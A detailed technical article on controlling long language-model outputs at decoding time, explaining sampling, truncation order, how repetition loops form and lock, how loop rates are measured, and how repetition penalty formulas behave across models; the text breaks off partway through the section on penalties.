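# Controlling Long Text Generation at Decoding Time: Repetition Penalties, Uncertainty-Based Stopping, Length Limits and Lookahead

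## How a language model writes a long text and where decoding can change it

Decoding is the procedure that turns a language model's predictions into text. The model uses a fixed set of numbers, its weights, to estimate how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A separate program picks a piece, adds it to the text and decides whether to continue. In a text of a few thousand words, it makes thousands of these choices, and any of them can go wrong. The output may repeat one sentence until it reaches a length limit, stop after a paragraph when the user wanted a chapter, or continue long after it has answered the question. Developers can retrain a model to reduce these faults, but decoding-time control takes fewer resources because it leaves the weights unchanged and alters only how the program picks each piece or when it stops.

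A language model writes text one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1. The program feeds the model the context, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. The model returns a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program chooses a token by some rule, appends it to the context and repeats the process. It stops when the chosen token is the stop token, a special token that marks the end of the output, or when the output reaches a length limit.

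Each appended token becomes part of the context for all later steps, so an early bad choice affects the rest of the text, and ordinary decoding never goes back to correct it. The text's length depends on when decoding selects the stop token, which competes with all other tokens at every step based on its logit. If the stop token's probability were a constant 1%, texts would average 100 tokens; at 0.1%, they would average 1,000. Real models give it almost no probability mid-sentence and much more at the end of a paragraph, but the probabilities that govern length are often small, and small changes to them add up over many steps.

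### One step in numbers

Suppose the text so far ends with a complete sentence, and suppose, to keep the sums short, that the vocabulary has only four tokens: "The", "She", "Then" and the stop token. The model gives them the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The four exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 31.19, so "The" has a probability of 20.09 / 31.19 = 0.644. The middle column of probabilities below lists all four results. The columns on either side list the probabilities at other temperatures, a setting explained later.

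| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| She | 2 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| Then | 1 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| Stop token | 0 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At temperature 1 the four terms are 0.283, 0.341, 0.213 and 0.110, which add up to about 0.95 nats. Since exp(0.95) is about 2.6, this is the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.6 equally likely tokens. Entropy is 0 nats when one token is certain, and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when four tokens are equally likely. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a science-fiction story written by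 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At one step, the most likely token had a probability of 0.45 and the entropy was 1.43 nats, equivalent to a choice among about four equally likely tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000.

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each exponential becomes exp(zᵢ + c), which is exp(c) times its old value, so the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. For example, subtracting 2 from the logits in the table gives 1, 0, −1 and −2, and "The" still has a probability of 2.72 / 4.22 = 0.644. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and whether a particular logit is positive or negative has no meaning by itself.

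The zero point of the logits differs between models. Training adjusts the logits only through the probabilities, so the zero point can drift, as Hollows (2026) pointed out in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*. Hollows measured the median logit of the top-ranked token in several models and got −161.4 for GPT-2 and +24.8 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Where the zero lies doesn't affect methods that subtract a fixed amount from one token's logit, but it does affect methods that treat positive and negative logits differently, including the most widely used repetition penalty.

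### Temperature and truncation

The simplest way to choose a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one ("The" in the example). The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature T controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by T before the softmax, so that pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). Values below 1 widen the gaps between logits and concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, while values above 1 narrow the gaps. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and as T grows without bound, all tokens become equally likely. Typical defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026).

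Sampling from a full vocabulary has a weakness. Tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely, but together they hold enough probability that the draw lands on one of them now and then. Truncation sampling discards this tail, rescales what is left so that it sums to one, and then draws. The common versions differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, only "The" and "She" survive in the example, at any temperature.
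- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 at temperature 1, "The" and "She" reach 0.881, so "Then" has to come in as well.
- Min-p sets a bar at a chosen fraction of the top token's probability and drops whatever falls below it. With a fraction of 0.1 the bar stands at 0.064, and the same three tokens clear it.

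Top-p and min-p both remove the stop token, which lowers the chance that the text ends at this point from 3% to zero. A setting that users choose for coherence can therefore also affect length.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p to cope with high temperatures. In one example, a model is continuing a sentence about rainbows, and the next word "light" has a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p allows "water", "moisture" and many other words. Min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight", because its cutoff rises and falls with the probability of the most likely token.

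Inference programs, the software that runs a model, differ in whether they apply temperature or truncation first. Hugging Face's Transformers library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it last. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp's server, *llama-server*, lists a default sequence that starts with the repetition penalties, continues through top-k, top-p and min-p, and ends with temperature. In the four-token example, "The", "She" and "Then" have a combined probability of only 0.898 at temperature 2. A program that applies temperature first and then top-p 0.9 therefore keeps all four tokens, including the stop token, which has a 10% chance of being chosen. If the program truncates first, it removes the stop token before applying temperature.

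With a real vocabulary the gap is far larger. At the story step Roush and colleagues examined, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 before truncation increased the number of tokens kept by top-p 0.9 from 4 to 51,845, and by min-p 0.1 from 4 to 8. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order, because dividing all the logits by one number doesn't change their ranking. How much the order matters depends on the temperature. La Rosa tested seven open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and found that reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. But on long structured outputs from Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, Roush and colleagues raised the score of top-p 0.95 at temperature 1.5 from 1% to 25% just by choosing the candidates before applying the temperature. It is therefore worth checking the order when copying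 settings from one program to another, at least above temperature 1.

### Why the most probable text is a bad text

Searching for the most probable text worked well for translation, where the input determines most of the output, but badly for stories and other open-ended writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) measured how often it led to repetition. GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, continued 5,000 openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, and the paper counted the texts that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% did. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable, reduced this to 28.94% when it kept 16 partial texts. The rate was 0.36% for top-p 0.95, a method the paper introduced, and 0.28% for human text.

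Human writing was much less probable per token than the text the search found, which suggests that the search had not missed some better and still more probable text. On average, GPT-2's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among about 12 equally likely options for human writing and 1.5 for the greedy text.

This gets worse in long texts, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A loop in which every token has a probability of 0.99 still has a joint probability of 0.13 after 200 tokens, while 200 tokens at 0.5 each come to less than one in 10⁶⁰. Maximising the product therefore favours loops. It also favours stopping, since a shorter text has fewer factors below one. Given one opening about a herd of unicorns, beam search with 64 or more partial texts favoured ending the output immediately. Wide beams generally produced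 less repetition, but Holtzman and colleagues noted that this was largely because their texts were shorter.

GPT-2 is small and old, but newer models also get stuck in loops. When Roush and colleagues ran greedy decoding on competition mathematics with reasoning models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, 50% to 61% of the reasoning traces ended in a loop.

Sampling can also produce wrong answers, which led to a different remedy the same year. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) illustrated the problem in *CTRL*, a paper on a 1.63-billion-parameter model of that name, with a question about the capital of Australia. The model ranks Canberra first but gives Melbourne and Sydney some probability, so sampling will sometimes pick one of them. Greedy decoding gets the answer right but then tends to repeat itself. They therefore proposed decoding greedily while discounting the score of every token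 already generated, with a strength of about 1.2. They added that this works only if the model has learned a sufficiently reliable distribution. Most of today's repetition penalties derive from this method.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, objected that top-k and top-p sampling treat only a symptom, because the model's probabilities are poor to begin with. They blamed the training objective, which they said leaves models with too much probability on repeats and frequent words, and they trained the model to make such text less likely. Their diagnosis may well be right, but it is little help to someone who has to use a model as it is. Methods for that situation are called "training-free", a term that excludes unlikelihood training and every other kind of fine-tuning. It also excludes a trained stopping classifier, a small extra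 network that learns from examples when an answer is complete, even though the language model's own weights stay the same. Training-free methods may still need tuning, and people usually set a penalty strength or an entropy threshold by trial on sample prompts.

### Four places to intervene

Within that boundary, a developer can change four things: the logits, the stopping rule, what happens to the stop token, and how far ahead the program looks before choosing.

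Most methods change the logits. Temperature and truncation do so at every step whatever the text contains, while repetition penalties depend on what the model has already written. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), for example, lowers a token's logit only if that token would extend a word-for-word repeat of earlier text. Changing one token's logit also changes the probabilities of the other tokens, because all the probabilities must sum to one. In the example, subtracting 1.5 from the logit of "The" lowers its probability from 0.644 to 0.287, so greedy decoding now picks "She". The probability of the stop token doubles from 0.032 to 0.064, even though its logit hasn't changed. A repetition penalty can therefore shorten a text as a side effect.

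A stopping rule ends generation without changing the model's probabilities. The simplest rule is a maximum number of tokens, which applies whether or not the text is finished. La Rosa found that, with a limit of 1,024 tokens and a temperature of 0.7, OLMo-3-7B reached the limit on 47% of its multiple-choice answers and Qwen3.5-9B on 29%. More selective rules compute a value at each step, such as the entropy, and end the answer when it crosses a threshold.

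A decoder can control length by changing logits to forbid or force the stop token. Setting the stop token's logit to minus infinity gives it a probability of exactly zero. The library EasyDeL does this until the output reaches a minimum length, and llama.cpp has an option that blocks the stop token permanently. Blocking every token except the stop token ends the text immediately. Neither operation changes the model's estimate of what should come next, so if the stop token ranked highest when it was blocked, the text continues with a token the model ranked lower.

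The remaining option is to examine possible continuations before choosing a token. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and its best successor 0.3, while token B has 0.4 and its best successor 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a pair with a probability of 0.18. Looking one step further finds the pair beginning with B, which has a probability of 0.36. Beam search works this way, and its record on open-ended text shows that lookahead helps only if it selects for something better than high probability. Lookahead also requires much more computation, since each continuation takes further runs of the model. Adjusting logits adds little by comparison. Weidmann and colleagues measured an overhead below 3% for their penalty, even with a context of 128,000 tokens.

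## Recognising the failures of long output and why loops persist

Long texts fail in different ways, and a remedy for one failure can make another worse. For example, a minimum length can keep a story from stopping after three chapters, but it prolongs a loop. The first step is therefore to identify the failure.

### Forms of failure

The most obvious failure is ending too early. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from VOLTBench, its benchmark of long writing tasks. When prompted for a diary covering 40 days, Qwen2.5-7B wrote three short chapters of a fantasy story, added a question from an imaginary user about the creatures in it, and stopped after 313 tokens. Other outputs ended early with a polite line such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Random sampling doesn't explain this, because under greedy decoding Qwen2.5-7B still averaged only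 14 sections when the prompt asked for 50, and 10 when it asked for 100.

Skipped sections are harder to spot. Another run on the same diary prompt produced a novel that had Chapters 1 to 10 in order, then skipped to Chapter 40, and ended with the closing marker the prompt had requested. A program that checked only the last chapter number or the closing marker would have accepted the text, but counting the headings would have revealed that 29 chapters were missing.

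He and colleagues looked for warning signs in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. When generation went well, attention to the instructions in the prompt peaked at the start of every new section. An unusually large peak came just before Qwen2.5-7B skipped to the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the peaks disappeared after about 1,500 tokens, and repetitive text followed. He and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations and name other possible causes, including a bias towards short texts in the training data.

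The most familiar failure is the word-for-word loop. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a 750-million-parameter model continuing an encyclopedia article under greedy decoding. After one sensible sentence, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence until the output ended.

Some loops change slightly with each repetition, so a search for exact repeats misses them. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 E2B to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans", though the numbering stayed correct. Lazaridis and colleagues call this collapse of a list onto one answer a soft loop.

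The term also suits text that keeps rephrasing a single point. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) reproduce a trace in which OpenThinker3-1.5B works on a contest problem about sorting twelve letters into two-letter words. The model restates, in slightly different sentences, that a word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. It briefly moves on, returns to the same point and ends up repeating a few fixed phrases.

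A text can also decay into a word list. In another VOLTBench case, a model wrote 18 normal chapters. Chapters 19 and 20 lost their punctuation and then their grammar, and chapter 21 turned into a string of compliments: "greatly esteemed highly revered extremely admirable exceptionally admired". Some of the phrases recurred, but in no fixed order, so a search for exact repeats can miss this failure too.

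The last failure, which Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping, is reasoning that keeps returning to the same doubt. When they asked Gemma 4 31B for the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, it could spend thousands of tokens on a single episode's title, proposing it, rejecting it and announcing a fresh start. The pattern appeared in the 26B and 31B models once the output limit rose to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the model lacks the fact it needs, although their experiments don't establish this. If they are right, blocking the repeated words won't help much, because the model still has no answer to give.

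### Measuring repetition

Researchers usually report the loop rate, the share of outputs that contain a loop, as their main figure. This rate depends on how they define a loop, and each research group defines it differently. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, require immediate repetition, while Pipis and colleagues count repeats anywhere in the response.

| Source | What counts as a loop |
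|---|---|
| Chen and Wang | A span of at least 4 tokens, at least 5 times in succession, covering at least 60 tokens |
| Pipis and colleagues | The same 30 consecutive tokens at least 20 times anywhere in the response |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | A span of 5 to 40 tokens at least 3 times at the end of the output, or at least 4 successive lines that are identical apart from list markers, capitals and spacing |

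These choices change the results considerably. Chen and Wang found loops in 13% of 1,780 outputs from three models. Requiring only 3 repeats and 30 tokens raised the rate to 17%, and requiring 10 repeats and 150 tokens lowered it to 9%. For OpenThinker3-1.5B under greedy decoding, Pipis and colleagues found a rate of 30% with their own definition and 84% when they counted any 10-token sequence with 10 repeats as a loop. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a formula that appeared many times in the solution.

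Lazaridis and colleagues ran two detectors on the same 400 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B. Their own detector flagged 74, and Liquid AI's flagged 181. They compared their detector with human judgement on 81 outputs. About 88% of the outputs it flagged were real loops, and it found about 82% of the loops that people saw. A loop rate is therefore useful for comparing two settings under one detector, but much less useful for comparing figures from different papers.

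A suffix-extension rate is the share of tokens that extend a word-for-word repeat of earlier text, so it can be measured without deciding how many repeats make a loop. A token counts if the few tokens before it occurred earlier in the same order and were followed by the same token. For example, "I love oranges. I love oranges." has eight tokens, counting the full stops. If a match must be at least two tokens long, the second "oranges" counts because "I love" also came before the first one. The final full stop counts because "love oranges" also came before the first full stop. Two tokens out of eight give a rate of 25%. The measure detects the first repeat, but it also counts legitimate repeats, such as full names, refrains and the field names in a data file.

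Distinct-n measures variety by dividing the number of different n-token sequences in a text by the total number of such sequences. The example contains seven pairs of neighbouring tokens, of which four are different, so its distinct-2 is 0.57. Ten copies of the sentence contain 39 pairs but still only four different ones, so distinct-2 drops to 0.10. The score also falls as ordinary prose gets longer, because common phrases recur, and a text that stops after one paragraph will usually score well. Comparisons are therefore fair only between texts of similar length.

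Averages of such measures can also mislead. On a related measure, He and colleagues found that 69% of the three-token sequences in their base model's outputs were repeats, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. A spread that wide makes the average a poor guide to any single output. It is better to report the distribution, or the share of outputs above some level, together with the number of sections and the length.

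### How a loop starts

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To find out why a model trained on such text repeats sentences so readily, they measured how its predictions change when the text already contains a repeat. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikitext-103, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one up to 100 times in a row. They then fed these texts to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy, without having the model generate any text itself.

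After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time, even in the random strings. Further copies raised the probabilities almost steadily until they levelled off near a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences with a high initial probability, whose probabilities rose faster and came close to their ceiling after a few copies.

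This self-reinforcement helps explain why greedy decoding is most prone to loops. Greedy decoding produces highly probable sentences, which reinforce themselves fastest, and it cannot leave a loop once the repeated token ranks first at every step. Sampling produces less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves more slowly, and it occasionally picks a token that breaks the pattern.

Self-reinforcement describes how the probabilities rise, but that rise may have more than one cause inside the model. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two ways of producing the same loop in Pythia, a family of open research models. They had the model greedily continue the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% of the continuations fell into a repeating cycle. For each of these natural prompts, they then built a second prompt containing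 only the looping phrase, written twice. The model continued it with the same cycle, apparently by copying the pattern in the prompt.

The outputs were identical, but the model's predictions differed. In Pythia-1.4B, the probabilities were high from the first cycle after a natural prompt, but started low and rose steeply in the copying condition. Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how much each attention head pushed the prediction towards the next token of the loop. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. One head pushed towards the loop after natural prompts and away from it in the copying condition. Two others were active in both conditions, and after natural prompts they peaked only when the text already contained two copies. A loop may therefore begin for one reason and then trigger a general copying mechanism that keeps it going.

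This evidence has limits. Mahaut and Franzon selected the natural prompts because greedy decoding from them led into a loop, and this selection alone favours high starting probabilities. They also estimated the heads' contributions without switching any heads off, so the link between heads and loops is only a correlation.

Lazaridis and colleagues did intervene, by editing the model's weights. Gemma 4 E2B looped in 13 of 128 test runs. When they disabled the three neurons that seemed to promote the loop most, 4 runs still looped, but on different constellation names, so other neurons could evidently sustain the same failure. When they repeated the analysis on more looping outputs, they found different layers involved. One faulty part therefore seems unlikely to account for all loops. This is a practical reason to use decoding-time controls, which act on the probabilities whatever mechanism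 produced them.

### Learning errors in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and they can loop heavily even when ordinary chat models from the same family hardly do. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. All the models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less as the temperature rose. The rates under greedy decoding were:

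| Model | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The most informative comparison is between QwQ-32B and the OpenThinker3 models, which learned from reasoning that QwQ-32B wrote. If they had learned its probabilities exactly, they would loop as rarely as it does. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. The effect of problem difficulty supports this conclusion, as OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

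The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". A stopping rule might help in these cases because the solution is already finished, whereas on a hard problem it would cut off an unfinished solution.

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which learning errors cause loops. The first occurs when the correct next step is hard to learn and going back is easy. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training examples take the correct step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four other plausible ones, the best it can do is divide the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Restating keeps its 30% and is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding restates the fact, returns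 to the same point and restates it again. In general, if going back has probability p and the model can't distinguish between n possible next steps, each step gets (1 − p)/n, and greedy decoding goes back whenever p is larger than that.

To test this, they trained a small transformer, with about 85 million parameters, to find its way through networks in which five paths leave a junction and only one leads to the goal. At each step, the training walks had a 0.3 probability of returning to the start. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, well below the 20% it would get by guessing, because it often went back and forth between the start and the junction. With shorter paths, which made the correct choice easier to learn, it succeeded nearly every time and didn't loop.

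The second mechanism requires only small, persistent errors. In another version of the task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random and started again after each wrong one. The trained model gave each path roughly the right probability of 0.2, but its slight preferences persisted, and it ranked the same path first at 80% of successive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding visited its most-used path 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. Success rose to about 99% at every positive temperature that Pipis and colleagues tested.

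How much temperature helps therefore depends on the size of the error. In the second task, walks at temperature 1 were about as long as ideal ones. In a variant of the first task, whose training walks also explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 needed walks 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. Similarly, on the contest problems, higher temperatures removed most of the loops from the OpenThinker3 models, but their responses stayed longer than QwQ-32B's. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap for this reason.

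There is some evidence of both mechanisms in real reasoning. In the problem about two-letter words, Pipis and colleagues cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's text just before its final loop, then had that model and QwQ-32B each continue greedily from there five times. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped every time and QwQ-32B never did. They also drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 to look for an idea that would advance the solution. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations and 1 of OpenThinker3-1.5B's. On another problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, repeating this cycle several times, much as the second mechanism would lead us to expect. These are single traces, though, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial task leaves out much of what happens in a real model.

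Their last experiment suggests that self-reinforcement can come from a small amount of repetitive training data. They replaced 0.1% of the training walks in the first task with walks that only looped. This barely changed the model's behaviour at the start of a walk, but once the model had gone back several times, the probability of going back again rose towards 1. A few repetitive documents in a large training set might have the same effect on a language model.

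### When a loop cannot end

Whether a running loop can end depends on the model's probabilities and on how the program selects from them. Chen and Wang start from the observation that, as long as a loop continues, its text is fixed. Each step has a known context, so it also has a known probability of continuing the loop. For a repeated span of L tokens, the probability of completing one more copy is the product

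Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

Here qᵢ is the probability that the program selects the i-th token of the span, after any temperature, penalty and truncation. The probability that the loop survives m more copies is the product of the next m values of Q, which usually rise with each copy because of self-reinforcement. A single run of the model over the repeated text gives all these probabilities. When Chen and Wang compared the formula with actual sampling, it predicted a survival probability of 0.786 and they observed 0.789.

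Suppose a loop has ten tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.99. With plain sampling, the probability Q of generating another complete copy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If Q stays constant, the expected number of further complete copies is Q / (1 − Q), which is about 9.5. The loop may run for a while, but it will eventually end.

With top-p 0.9 added, the loop token reaches the threshold alone at each of the ten positions, so top-p discards every other token and the loop token's probability rises from 0.99 to exactly 1. Q is then also 1, and only the length limit can end the text. Chen and Wang call a position locked when the loop token is the only candidate left. A loop needs only one unlocked position to have a chance of ending before the length limit.

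The condition for a lock depends on the selection rule. In the table below, q is the model's probability for the loop token and r is its probability for the strongest alternative. The last two columns apply the rules to two example pairs of q and r.

| Selection rule | Locked when | q = 0.85, r = 0.05 | q = 0.90, r = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without truncation | Never | Open | Open |
| Top-p 0.9 | q ≥ 0.9 | Open | Locked |
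| Min-p 0.1 | r < 0.1 × q | Locked | Open |
| Greedy decoding | q > r | Locked | Locked |

With top-p at any threshold above 0.5, whether a position locks, leaving the loop token as the only choice, depends only on that token's own probability. Min-p compares the loop token with the next most likely token, so it can lock a position at a lower probability if the remainder is spread over many weak alternatives. Greedy decoding locks as soon as the loop token ranks first. Applying top-k before top-p, as llama.cpp does by default, can only make a lock easier, because it removes some of the alternatives before top-p adds up the probabilities.

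Whether a position locks also depends on the order of temperature and truncation. If truncation comes first, as in llama.cpp, temperature has no effect on locks, because it can't restore a removed token. If temperature comes first, as in Transformers, a setting below 1 increases the loop token's lead before top-p is applied. The threshold follows from the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), which are 2.197 for q = 0.9. A temperature of 0.7 multiplies the required log-odds by 0.7, giving 1.538, so top-p 0.9 locks every position where the model gives the loop token a probability of at least 0.823. With min-p 0.1 at the same temperature, the loop token needs to be only 5 times as probable as its rival, instead of 10 times. A user who lowers the temperature to get more careful text also makes loops harder to leave. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. At 1.5, the threshold for top-p 0.9 rises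 to 0.964.

Chen and Wang measured how often real models meet these conditions. They used eleven instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. For each model they took 150 spans, including English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, lines of dialogue, list items and code. They fed the model up to 200 copies of each span and counted it as locked if every position stayed locked through the last ten copies. Five of the models cover the range of results:

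| Model | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 71% | 85% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 88% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all eleven models, top-p 0.9 locked 71% to 100% of the spans, and sampling without truncation locked none. Min-p 0.1 was no better than top-p on any model.

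The experiment also extended Xu and colleagues' measurements to newer models and longer loops. The log-odds of the typical loop token rose steeply over the first few copies, then kept rising slowly in most models. After 200 copies they ranged from 6 for Llama-3.2-3B, a probability of 0.998, to 18 for Gemma-2-9B, which leaves a chance of about one in 66 million for any other token. The typical token passed the top-p 0.9 threshold after a single copy. A loop locks completely only when every token passes that threshold, and half of the sentences reached that point only after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. An intervention in the first few copies therefore has much less to overcome than a later one.

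### Loops that reach the limit without a lock

The lock measurements show what happens once a model has repeated a span many times, but not how often it gets that far, because Chen and Wang supplied the copies themselves. In a separate experiment, they let models write freely for up to 3,000 tokens. Structured outputs such as tables, logs and lists looped far more often than prose. With the developers' recommended settings, 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs contained a loop and none of its prose did. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 16% and 7%.

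Many of these loops didn't need a lock to last. Chen and Wang generated 360 structured outputs per model with the recommended settings and again with a temperature of 0.6 and no truncation, where a lock is impossible. They counted the outputs in which a loop ran to the length limit:

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
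| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation at temperature 0.6 made only a modest difference, because a loop with a very small chance of ending will probably outlast a limited text. After 200 copies, the typical loop in Qwen3-8B had about a 1 in 6,300 chance of ending per copy under plain sampling. If the repeated span is 20 tokens long, 150 copies fit into 3,000 tokens, and at that rate the loop has a 98% chance of filling them all. A user who sees a loop run to the limit therefore can't conclude that top-p caused it, and switching top-p off may change little.

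Raising the temperature to 1 helped more, but it can damage the rest of the text. At that temperature without truncation, the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced fell from 66% under the recommended settings to 47%, although Qwen3-4B's share rose from 34% to 40%. A repetition penalty is more selective because it lowers the logit of the loop token itself, but it is guaranteed to break a loop only if it keeps growing for as long as the loop continues.

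## Penalising repeated tokens

The most common remedy for repetition is to lower the logit of every token that has already appeared. Nearly every inference program offers this penalty, which takes one setting and very little computing time. But it also penalises tokens that normally recur, such as commas, closing brackets and characters' names. How much harm this does depends on the penalty's formula and strength, and on the kind of text.

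### The formulas and what counts as seen

The multiplicative penalty, which most programs call repetition_penalty, has a single parameter θ. A value of 1 switches it off, and typical settings lie between 1.1 and 1.3. A seen token with logit z gets the new logit

z′ = z / θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z × θ if z < 0

Unseen tokens keep their logits. The original version from the CTRL paper divided both positive and negative logits by the penalty. Dividing a negative logit makes the token more likely, since −6 divided by 1.2 is −5. Hollows traces the separate treatment of positive and negative logits to a bug report that Hugging Face received in 2019.

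The presence and frequency penalties subtract instead. If a token has appeared c times, then

z′ = z − β × [c > 0] − α × c

Here β is the presence penalty, α is the frequency penalty, and [c > 0] equals 1 for a seen token and 0 for an unseen one. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.2, a token that has appeared four times has 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3 subtracted from its logit. In any model, subtracting 1 from a token's logit divides its probability relative to any unseen token by 2.72. Like the presence penalty, the multiplicative penalty ignores the count, so it penalises a token's fiftieth appearance no more than its second.

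Programs differ in how far back they check for repeated tokens. By default, llama.cpp checks only the last 64. If a loop repeats a span longer than that, a token that occurs once per span leaves the window before it is due again, so the penalty doesn't apply to it. Hollows also found that a bug in llama.cpp switched the penalty off when the window was set to −1, which the documentation describes as the whole context.

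Transformers applies its penalty to the whole input, including the prompt. vLLM evidently does the same, because in Hollows's test on GPT-2 Large it produced the same tokens as Transformers from 32-token prompts. The penalty therefore applies from the first generated token to the names in a user's question, the terms in a document to summarise and the variables in a program to complete.

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, sets θ to 1.1 by default, so some people use a penalty without having chosen one. Hollows found the multiplicative formula in fifteen inference programs. Hosted services usually offer the presence and frequency penalties. The standard generation function in Transformers has only the multiplicative penalty, while vLLM offers all three.

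### The same setting on different models

The effect of the multiplicative penalty depends on whether a logit is positive or negative, even though adding a constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose a seen token has the highest logit, 20, and an unseen token is next with 18. A penalty of 1.1 lowers the 20 to 18.2, so the seen token still ranks first. A penalty of 1.3 lowers it to 15.4, and the unseen token ranks first instead. If 25 is first subtracted from every logit, the two logits become −5 and −7. A penalty of 1.3 then lowers the −5 to −6.5, and the seen token still ranks first.

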